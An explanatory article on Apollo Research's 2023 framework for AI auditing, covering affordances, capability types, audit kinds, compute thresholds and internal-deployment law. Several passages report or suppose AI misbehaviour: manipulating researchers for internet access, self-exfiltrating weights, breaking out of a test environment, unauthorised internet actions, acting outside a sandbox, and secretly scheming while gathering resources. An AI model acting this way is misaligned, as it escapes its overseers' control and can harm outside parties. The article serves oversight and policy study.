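# Apollo Research's "A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" (2023)

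## The paper and the terms it defines

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* is a policy paper on how auditors and regulators could check advanced AI systems before they do serious damage. Its eight authors worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Lee Sharkey conceived the paper, drafted every section and did the final editing. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir edited it substantially, Dan Braun and Marius Hobbhahn commented on its concepts, Jérémy Scheurer and Lucius Bushnaq supplied technical comments and references, and Charlotte Stix and Mikita Balesni helped with the figures.

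"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" works backwards from an AI system's effects on the world through nine causes of the system's behaviour, which are covered by five kinds of audit. The paper gives special prominence to one cause, "affordances", which are the resources and opportunities for action that a system has, such as internet access. It recommends that any proposal to change a system's affordances go through an audit.

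Apollo published the paper on its website on 8 November 2023. The same text appeared on Preprints.org, a server for unreviewed manuscripts, on 18 January 2024. Citations use both years. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites it as "Sharkey et al., 2024", while a literature review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), cites it as "Sharkey et al., 2023".

### Scope, and a wide sense of "audit"

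Sharkey and colleagues consider only extreme risks from frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They leave out bias and fairness, as well as systems with narrow uses, such as autonomous weapons. They put safety ahead of cost, political viability and the technical barriers of 2023, though they believe regulators could and should adopt everything they propose.

Sharkey and colleagues use "audit" to include risk assessments and evaluations, such as a test of whether a system can help someone build a weapon. Many people associate the word with a compliance audit, in which an auditor compares an organisation or a system with a fixed set of rules. Sharkey and colleagues call this the ideal where it is possible. They use the broader meaning because in 2023 they thought compliance audits mostly weren't possible, since the science of AI safety was young and the standards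 an auditor would check against were still emerging.

Two earlier frameworks are close precursors to Apollo's. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided the necessary tests into tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and tied the results to decisions about training, deployment and security. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of auditing: governance audits of the developer, model audits before anyone adapts the model to a particular use, and application audits of the products built on it.

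Some of what looks new in the Apollo paper had already appeared in Mökander and colleagues' and Shevlane and colleagues' papers. Mökander and colleagues had argued that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance about language models, partly because standards had yet to emerge and partly because one model serves many sectors with different norms. Shevlane and colleagues had asked developers to re-evaluate a model before expanding its access to external tools, if the change could increase risk. They also wanted models tested both with and without such tools. Sharkey and colleagues add a vocabulary for explaining why a new tool matters. They also claim that affordances cause risk more directly than the passage from training to deployment, which they think the earlier frameworks were based on.

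### Systems, with models as the simplest case

The paper defines a model as an architecture plus its weights, the numbers learned in training. An AI system is the model plus any "system parameters", meaning the prompts a developer places before the user's own and any retrieval database the model draws text from. A model on its own counts as a system with no system parameters.

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot attack computer networks. If a developer puts the documentation for a piece of hacking software into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the system may then be able to mount attacks. This is possible because language models can pick up a skill from text in front of them without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. An auditor therefore needs to assess the whole system, not just the model.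 For the same reason, Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit when a developer changes the system's retrieval database, or changes the prompt enough to alter what the system can do.

Later measurements support the choice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model scored very differently under different harnesses (the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools and controls when it stops). On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 2 to 4 points that, according to the paper, researchers typically report as a real advance between models. An auditor can therefore learn rather little about a product from a score for "the model".

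### Affordances and three kinds of capability

The Apollo paper defines an affordance as any resource or opportunity in a system's environment that the system can use to influence the world. The word comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal. An AI system's affordances can include internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm and a population of users. Developers control affordances through decisions about deployment and training, guardrails such as output filters, and security.

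With this term in hand Sharkey and colleagues split "capability" in three.

- **Absolute capabilities** are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage, saved on a disk that nobody has loaded, is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system may be absolutely capable of browsing the web and yet, without an internet connection, not contextually capable of it.
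- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is. The example is GPT-4, which in 2023 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, given a browser, find an online calculator. (The arithmetic was an illustration for its time and is no guide to current models.)

A model's absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities can change independently. While a developer trains a language model on a fixed body of text, the model can only predict the next piece of that text, so its contextual and reachable capabilities stay tiny even though its absolute capabilities may be growing fast.

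The paper gives these definitions in words only. A little set notation, which is not the authors' own, shows how they fit together. Let $B(a)$ be the set of behaviours possible for a system with affordances $a$. Let $a_0$ be the affordances it has now, and $R$ the collection of all the sets of affordances it can get to from there, $a_0$ included. Then

$$\text{contextual} = B(a_0), \qquad \text{reachable} = \bigcup_{a \in R} B(a), \qquad \text{absolute} = \bigcup_{\text{all } a} B(a).$$

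Each set contains the one before it. The last expression does not include the present affordances $a_0$, so Sharkey and colleagues' claim that new affordances leave absolute capabilities constant follows from the definition, and no experiment could overturn it.

The notation also shows that $R$, what a system can get hold of, depends on what the system can already do. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it can manipulate the researchers into granting internet access, then it has a very large reachable set despite a very small $B(a_0)$, because the behaviour it needs, persuasion, is already available through the terminal. Of the three notions, reachable capability fits this worry best and is probably the hardest to measure, since an evaluator has to follow every chain of acquisitions beyond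 its first step.

It is also the least precisely defined. If GPT-4 already has a browser, a calculator is a click or two away, and one could equally say that GPT-4 can add the numbers now. Whether addition counts as contextual or merely reachable depends on how finely one divides affordances and how long "right now" lasts, and the paper specifies neither.

### Propensity

Sharkey and colleagues define propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, which usually declined politely when a user asked for harmful content. By "jailbreaking" it, or writing prompts that got round the refusal, users showed that it could still produce such content. The harmful text was therefore in $B(a)$ throughout, and the tendency to refuse affected only how often the model produced it.

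The paper offers no way to measure this, and for some time there was little in the way of formal theory. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, supply one. They point out that more of a capability always helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Take a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at \$15. A reckless system picks the \$500 and an overcautious one the \$10, so both fail, and neither fails for want of ability. They model the chance of success as a hill,

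$$P(\text{success}) = c \cdot \sigma\big(k(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(k(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the band that suits the task, $k$ sets how steep the sides are, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $c$ scales the peak to 1. Push the upper limit to infinity and the hill turns into the ordinary curve for a capability, on which more is never worse.

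Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that the distinction is useful, but the four traits tested were fairly mild: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Measuring these is still far from measuring a tendency to deceive. The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes using system prompts to shift a model along such scales. Under the Apollo definitions, each of those prompts makes a different system, so a propensity belongs to a model under a given prompt, and an auditor's finding about it may no longer hold when the prompt changes.

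### Borrowed abilities

The calculator example exposes a serious problem with the definition of absolute capability. Six-digit addition was a reachable capability for GPT-4, and all reachable capabilities are absolute, so GPT-4 was absolutely capable of six-digit addition even though the calculator did the adding. If any tool can count as an affordance, a system's absolute capabilities include whatever the best conceivable tool can do, as long as the system can operate it. By the letter of the definition, a weak model with access to a much stronger one has the stronger model's abilities.

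Sharkey and colleagues cannot mean that absolute capabilities include everything a system could do with any possible tool, because other things they write would then be false. They hold that absolute capabilities grow during training, but once a system can operate tools at all, the range of things it could do with every possible tool has little room left to grow. They also suggest that if researchers could look inside a system and establish that it had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a bioweapon. But with a search engine, the system might look the answer up. In both places they seem to mean what the system itself contributes, which is narrower than their definition. An auditor could isolate that contribution by holding the tools fixed and comparing systems, for example by testing what one system can do with a browser that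 a simpler system with the same browser cannot.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a version of this difficulty in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think most practitioners hold that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some conditions, and they find this view too weak. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "57" when asked for 23 plus 34, without having added anything. They also argue that reliability is necessary. A program that picks every word fragment at random has some chance of producing any text, but it would be absurd to credit it with the ability to write every text. The Apollo definition refers only to behaviours a system "could exhibit" and does not mention reliability. Apollo does exclude the random output of untrained systems, which suggests that they saw the problem, but a trained system can also produce a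 behaviour by chance.

Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional test. A model has an ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. An evaluator can check that explanation by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. These checks rule out a model that always outputs 57, but not a system that consults a calculator, which will pass both. The reliability requirement also needs adjusting for safety work. Harding and Sharadin concede that a single occurrence of a harmful output such as hate speech may be cause for concern, and an auditor looking for catastrophic abilities has reason to prefer an overly broad definition.

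### Where the system ends

The two papers disagree about prompts. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat prompts as test conditions, like the lighting under which someone inspects a vase. On their view, a better prompt reveals an ability the model already had. Sharkey and colleagues hold that changing the system prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities, because the system as a whole then computes a different function.

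Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of boundary as largely a matter of convention, which seems right, but the choice has consequences. Counting the prompt as part of the system helps a regulator know when to look again. But the same text then counts differently depending on who adds it, which is odd. If the developer puts the hacking documentation in the system prompt, the result is a new system, but if a user pastes it in, the result is the old system in a new situation. A regulator who considered only the first case would underestimate any product whose users can write long prompts.

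Scaffolding makes it even harder to separate affordances from capabilities. The term covers arrangements that pass one AI system's output to another system or to a copy of the same one. In "Tree of Thought", for instance, one system proposes several next steps towards an answer and a second judges which are worth pursuing. Sharkey and colleagues class the program that passes the output as an affordance, and the prompts that tell each model what to do with its input as part of what shapes capability. Plugins also involve both, since a plugin usually comes with a prompt that teaches the system to use it. A single product change can therefore both alter a system's affordances and turn it into a different system.

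By 2026 this had become normal. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses and counts the 45 combinations as separate systems. Four of the harnesses are public products, each with its own tools, built-in instructions and way of managing history. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree in their ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, with wide uncertainty around the low figure. The paper recommends varying the scaffold when evaluating a model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured when evaluating a deployed product.

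That second option sets a wider boundary than Sharkey and colleagues did, one that includes both prompts and programs. This makes little difference to when audits happen, because they want an audit after either kind of change. It matters more for their account of risk, which treats absolute capabilities and affordances as independent axes, with the level of scrutiny rising along each. A developer who ships a new harness changes both at once, and an auditor who tests the product before and after cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each without swapping the tools and the prompts one at a time.

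## The causal chain and the five kinds of audit

Sharkey and colleagues base their case for auditing on the many things that shape what an AI system does, including prompts and tools. An AI system can harm people only through its behaviour, and most causes of that behaviour are in place well before anyone gets hurt. For example, a developer picks the training data, connects the system to the internet, and does or doesn't secure the weights. With catastrophic risks, it is too late to start auditing once harmful behaviour shows up in the world. An auditor who examines the causes can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it.

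Examining several causes also means that no single check has to be perfect. If an evaluation misses a dangerous skill, the system may still lack the tools to use it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a companion post published five days later, adds that good tests help research. Without them, a developer may learn that a system is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) only after releasing it, so the first attempt at alignment has to work. If tests catch misaligned systems earlier, developers get many attempts and can learn from the failures.

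### The nine determinants

Sharkey and colleagues call the nine causes "determinants". The table lists them from the closest to the system's behaviour to the furthest. Its last column combines the paper's text with Apollo Research's summary of what each audit covers.

| Determinant | What an auditor examines | Main recommendation | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Proposed changes to users, tools, training environment or guardrails | Audit every such proposal | Deployment, training design, security |
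| Absolute capabilities and propensities | Whether the system can do dangerous things, and whether it tends to | Evaluate throughout training and afterwards, with enforceable plans for bad results | System evaluation |
| Mechanistic structure | The algorithms the network has learned | Add interpretability to evaluations as soon as possible | System evaluation |
| Learning | What training, prompts and retrieved text may teach the system | Match the audit to the expected gain in capability | System evaluation |
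| Effective compute and training data | Computation, efficiency and dangerous content | Assess slightly smaller systems before approving a larger one; filter the data | Training design |
| Security | Defences against theft, misuse and escape | Adopt military-grade information security | Security |
| Deployment design | Who gets access, when, and to what | Audit deployment plans | Deployment |
| Training-experiment design | Choices of data, algorithms, compute and affordances during training | Assess the risks before training starts | Training design |
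| Governance and institutions | Incentives and responsibilities | Make developers transparent enough for regulators to govern them | Governance |

System evaluations are harder for propensities than for capabilities. An evaluator can show that a system has a dangerous capability by finding one setting in which it appears, but to show that the system has no tendency to use it, they would have to test every possible setting, or at least a representative sample of an enormous number. Behavioural tests can't prove that a capability is absent either. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a network, but thought the methods of 2023 were too immature to support confident claims.

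Further upstream, effective compute is hard to measure. It is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency with which the developer uses it. Developers can count the computation, but in 2023 researchers had no agreed measure of algorithmic progress. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that auditors track this progress inside AI companies, since auditors would have the access, the expertise and some independence. They also propose that auditors assess a slightly smaller system before a developer trains a larger one. Small steps should make surprises smaller but can't rule them out, because nobody could reliably predict the scale at which a given capability would appear.

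Filtering the training data has a similar weakness. Even if a developer removes texts on making a dangerous chemical, the system may still work out the method from what it knows about similar, safe compounds. Sharkey and colleagues recommend filtering anyway, on the grounds that figuring something out is harder than being taught it.

Deployment audits and security audits both concern affordances. A deployment auditor checks whether the developer is about to give a system too many affordances on purpose, and a security auditor checks whether the system could gain too many by accident, by theft or by its own efforts. Two cases show the difference. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems from a test environment with an internet connection that nobody knew was open. Anthropic's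 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. A security audit might have found the open connection in the first case, but in the second an auditor would have had to question the decision to give the model access.

For governance audits, Sharkey and colleagues adopt three tasks from *Auditing large language models*: reviewing whether a developer's governance structures are adequate, creating a record of how it built the system, and mapping who is responsible for what. That earlier framework would give auditors privileged access to facilities, documents and staff, but would leave the developer responsible for acting on their report. Apollo Research extends these audits to regulators and auditors as well as developers.

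### Why affordances, and not deployment, should trigger an audit

The argument for tying audits to affordances goes roughly like this:

1. The harm a system can do depends on its contextual and reachable capabilities, meaning what it can do in its actual situation and what it could do from there.
2. If its absolute capabilities are fixed, its affordances determine both.
3. Deployment raises risk because it expands affordances. More people use the system, and more of the world's software connects to it.
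4. Affordances can also expand without deployment. A system that trains by interacting with the real world can already affect that world.
5. Auditors should therefore review any proposal to change a system's affordances, and deployment is one such change.

The third step is hard to dispute. Shevlane and colleagues had described deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world, and had suggested that even internal deployments could require evaluation first. There has since been a real example of the fourth step. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent still in training acted outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, without being told to.

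Sharkey and colleagues overstate the point, though, when they write that the line between training and deployment matters for risk only because it reflects affordances. Training is also when a system gains most of its absolute capabilities, which is why their framework includes training design audits even for systems that train offline, with almost no affordances. Their recommendation doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since changes in affordances can deserve an audit even if other events do too.

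"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" lists four factors that affect a system's affordances. The first is distribution, which covers how many people the system interacts with and how deeply others have built it into their own systems, whether through planned releases, leaks or theft. The second is tools and scaffolding. The third is online training, in which the system's outputs help produce its training data. This usually requires an environment the system can act on. The fourth is guardrails, which limit affordances. For example, a developer might require an agent to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself.

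Sharkey and colleagues chart absolute capabilities and affordances on two independent axes, with the amount of auditing rising along both. A weak system with millions of users needs more auditing than the same system in a laboratory, and a strong system in a laboratory needs more than a weak one in a laboratory. Because the chart has no units, it doesn't show whether the weak system with millions of users needs more auditing than the strong one in the laboratory.

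Apollo Research also concedes that capabilities and affordances may become positively correlated at high levels of capability. Expensive, capable systems are targets for theft, and a sufficiently capable system might copy its own weights out of the developer's computers (self-exfiltration). Either would give the system affordances that nobody approved.

This is a large concession, because limiting a system's affordances protects people only as long as the limits hold, and the limits are most likely to fail for the systems where they matter most. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that developers should be careful about building highly capable systems at all. The decisive audit for such systems would have to come before training, when there are hardly any affordances to review.

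### One model, from pretraining to open weights

Suppose a developer trains a language model, uses it internally and eventually publishes it. The framework assigns different audits along the way.

The developer begins with offline pretraining on a fixed body of text, which greatly increases the model's absolute capabilities but barely changes its contextual and reachable capabilities. Before the run, auditors review the training design, including the data, the planned compute and the results from smaller systems. Evaluators then test the model at intervals during the run, and security auditors check how the weights are protected. Apollo Research acknowledges that auditing only after pretraining is based on the assumption that the model could not have escaped during pretraining.

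The next step, fine-tuning, is further training to improve or adapt the model. It changes both absolute capabilities and propensities, sometimes by more than the amount of computation would suggest. The paper's example is *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), in which Tay, Wei and colleagues worked with PaLM, a Google language model trained to predict the next piece of text. They trained it a little longer on a mixture of tasks that included filling in missing passages. They expected the method to need 0.1% to 1% of the original training computation, and for the largest model it took 0.16%. When they applied the method to a partly trained version of that model, the result matched the finished PaLM with about half the total computation.

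Sharkey and colleagues call such improvements drastic, which is a slight overstatement. On a set of difficult tasks, the score for physics questions rose from 7.6 to 12.5, but the score for logical sequences fell from 92.3 to 86.5. Still, under a rule based on the amount of extra training, an increase of 0.16% would hardly count. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want training design audits and evaluations to be proportionate to the capability that a phase of training may add, however short the phase. This requires predicting the gain, but they admit that good predictive models did not exist.

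Fine-tuning can also be a substantial part of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. This is weak evidence about commercial systems, which are much larger and could benefit more from extra pretraining. The timing of audits is a more practical problem. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). There may be no obvious point at which fine-tuning has finished and an audit can begin.

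The developer then gives its staff access to the model and equips the model with a web browser and a code interpreter. This sharply increases the model's contextual and reachable capabilities, but its absolute capabilities stay the same unless the tools come with new prompts that turn it into a different system. Apollo Research counts internal deployment as a change in affordances, so this step calls for a deployment audit even though the model hasn't left the company. Evaluators test the model with its new tools, and security auditors check that it has no more access than the developer intended.

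Developers release a model to outsiders in stages, first to trusted researchers and finally to the public. Each stage brings another jump in contextual and reachable capabilities, and each needs its own deployment audit. Researchers can use the early stages to estimate the model's absolute capabilities before millions of people start connecting it to tools and scaffolds that the developer never tried.

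Last, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Users can remove the guardrails and attach any tools they like, which brings the model's reachable capabilities much closer to its absolute capabilities. Some will fine-tune the model into new systems with absolute capabilities that nobody has evaluated. The deployment audit has to show before release that the risks are small enough, because the developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

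### The most demanding proposals

Four of the recommendations would give regulators or auditors considerable power over AI research.

The broadest proposal would require developers to register certain training experiments in advance and obtain approval before starting. Developers, auditors and regulators would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would have the final say. Sharkey and colleagues are inconsistent about which experiments they mean. One recommendation covers systems with large affordances and highly capable systems trained with large amounts of effective compute. Under another, high capability, large affordances or a large compute budget is enough by itself. Neither recommendation sets a numerical threshold, so it is impossible to tell how many training runs would need approval.

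Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested, more tentatively, that a mature system of governance could require outside approval for a risky training run. Apollo Research's later, less coercive proposal, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), asks developers to let outsiders examine partly trained versions of a model, its training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. The reason is that a model might reveal hidden goals midway through training and conceal them by the end. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether such goals are easier to detect during training, and it has a stake in the answer because it intends to carry out these assessments. It doesn't expect regulation to require them in time, so it relies mainly on voluntary cooperation.

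A second proposal is to assess the risks of capabilities research before publication. More efficient algorithms increase the effective compute available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, and companies have an incentive to publish because it brings prestige and helps them recruit. Sharkey and colleagues cite nuclear technology as a precedent for controls. In the main text they write only that policymakers may consider such controls necessary, but in their list of recommendations they tell policymakers to implement them.

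Apollo Research also wants someone to track the weights of highly capable models, so that every copy is secure and its location is known. Nobody can do this for weights that anyone may download. Taken literally, the proposal would ban open release of highly capable models, but Apollo's stated rule on open release requires only a demonstration of safety.

The last proposal applies to auditors. Some evaluations deliberately bring out dangerous capabilities, and Sharkey and colleagues compare these to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They propose that the riskiest work require official certification, a risk assessment beforehand and controls on who sees the results. Auditors could report to regulators without necessarily informing the developer or other scientists. These rules would apply only to models considerably larger than those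 of 2023, to avoid hampering a young field. Withholding results could prevent dangerous knowledge from spreading, but could also leave a developer unaware of what it needs to fix.

### In what sense the framework is causal

The framework is causal in the everyday sense that it lists factors that influence a system's behaviour and that people can change. Researchers who study causation formally usually use the term more strictly. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares the three main approaches: potential outcomes, which compare what happens with and without an intervention; structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes; and directed acyclic graphs, diagrams of arrows that never loop back. Sharkey and colleagues use none of these. Their framework is qualitative, with no equations and no estimates of how strongly one factor affects another.

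The causal map is also less tidy than the word "chain" suggests. A network's learned algorithms constitute its capabilities rather than producing them later, so the step between the two is closer to a change of description than to a cause. The map has loops too, because greater capability can bring new affordances through theft or escape, and a system that trains online can use new affordances to gain more capability. Drawing this as a directed acyclic graph would require separate nodes for the same variable at different times.

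The map still shows where someone could intervene. For example, it shows a regulator that filtering training data and securing model weights might both reduce the risk of a biological attack, but it doesn't show which would reduce the risk more or which to pay for first.

Answering that takes estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into scenarios and model each with four factors. In simplified form,

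$$\text{expected annual harm} = N \times r \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of people or groups attempting an attack, $r$ is how often each tries in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a success. An attempt usually has several steps, each with its own chance of success. Say, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps, and that the chances of getting through them, given success so far, are 90%, 90% and 5%. An AI system that makes the first step certain raises the overall chance of success by about 11%. One that raises the last step from 5% to 10% doubles it. The last step is the bottleneck, and a safeguard there would do far more good than one at the start.

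*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. It uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a baseline, which is the risk with little or no use of AI. Cybersecurity experts then estimate how much AI changes the factors in one scenario, and language models supply the estimates for other scenarios. Repeated simulation combines these uncertain estimates into a range for the overall risk.

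These numbers rest heavily on judgement, because there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. But its predictions can be tested. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers have to revise it. The claim that auditing should increase with capabilities and affordances is probably right, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

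## Reception of the affordance idea, and rival triggers for oversight

No regulator can audit every AI system, so an auditing regime needs a trigger, an event or number that brings a system under scrutiny. Sharkey and colleagues chose changes in affordances, because these determine what a system with given abilities can do. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other triggers. The main American and European laws cover models based on the computation used to train them, and many of the duties they impose begin when a developer releases a model to outsiders.

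### Training compute

A developer has to plan and pay for computation before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a run will cross a legal compute threshold. Nobody needs to predict what the model will be able to do, which is an advantage because such predictions are poor. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. Requiring good forecasts before a rule applies might therefore delay oversight for a long time.

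The most defensible version of the idea, recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), uses compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs. Regulators would also update the threshold and add other measures over time.

The EU's AI Act sets its training threshold at $10^{25}$ floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses $10^{26}$.

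These figures count operations but ignore how well a developer uses them. Effective compute includes efficiency, but Sharkey and colleagues called it "impractical for use as a policy lever" and expected regulators to fall back on raw compute and estimates of algorithmic progress. (Their own recommendations nonetheless include strict controls on training above "a certain level of effective compute".)

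Efficiency matters a great deal over a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed after $t$ years to match what takes $10^{26}$ operations today is

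$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}, \qquad C(2) = \frac{10^{26}}{36} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}.$$

Within two years, then, a developer could train an equally capable model while staying well below both thresholds. The compute needed would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. Cutting a threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ therefore gives a regulator about 15 more months. Progress may slow, but even at threefold a year the cut would give only about 25 months.

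Some capable models are already below the Californian threshold. On 4 December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A forum user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread points out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed $10^{26}$, because McCandlish said only "most". So the threshold probably still covers some of the strongest models, but it doesn't reliably identify all the dangerous ones.

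Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, since some models near the frontier evidently used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks attributed to leading models. The worry about cost is more serious, since Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

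A fixed threshold therefore gets worse over time, because it covers more models as budgets grow and misses a growing number of capable ones as methods improve. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide what it is for, since a regulator interested only in the frontier should keep raising it, while one worried about a particular dangerous ability should keep lowering it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating companies rather than models. Oversight could be triggered by a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute, instead of by the number of operations in a training run. This spares small developers, and a company can't escape oversight by training more efficiently. But a regulator can't use annual spending to decide when to look, because a company's budget is the same the day before it connects a model to its production servers as the day after.

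The other alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms reduce loss just as more compute does, so loss tracks effective compute more closely than a count of operations does. But it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which now includes much of its skill at coding and science. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures alongside it.

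### Release to outsiders

Release has the advantage of being hard to hide. Customers want a stable product, so the developer settles on a version that an evaluator can test. After release, users, researchers, journalists and competitors report problems, whether or not the developer wants them to. Starting legal duties at release also exempts most ordinary research.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what such rules leave out by comparing the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The federal bill has the widest gap. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying non-compliant systems does not cover a system that never leaves the company.

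The two state laws do address internal use. They require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

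The European rules are broader in scope because they apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal systems connected to tools. However, developers must provide detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety process.

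These gaps matter because a model may have more dangerous affordances inside the company than outside it. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read proprietary code, change experimental code or start training runs. A public chatbot has far more users but none of these affordances. Apollo argues that deployment increases risk by expanding affordances. This is right about the number of users, but the same model may lose its most powerful tools when it is released. This is a good reason to base oversight on a model's affordances rather than its release.

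Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's compute, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but often can't demand this information until it has done so. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally. A trigger based on affordances would face the same difficulty, since nobody outside a company can tell when its engineers give a model another tool.

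### Apollo's later work

Apollo later applied the affordance idea to internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper borrows the 2023 definition of an AI system and compares the safeguards, affordances and permissions of an internal system with those of its public counterpart. It adds that, in internal use, staff or other AI systems may have privileged access, and the company may apply the system to especially valuable work, above all AI research.

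In one of the two main scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, a system secretly pursues its own goals while automating research, and gathers access and resources along the way. In the 2023 paper's terms, its reachable capabilities grow without anyone making a single large decision to expand them. They recommend that companies test for such scheming before internal use, restrict who may use the system and for what, and set up two bodies, one to oversee internal deployment decisions and one to monitor the systems in use.

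They also reported in April 2025 that most of the more than 20 legal texts they reviewed could be read as covering internal deployment, because "deploy" needn't mean public release. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both signed later that year, define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and cover internal use only through separate provisions.

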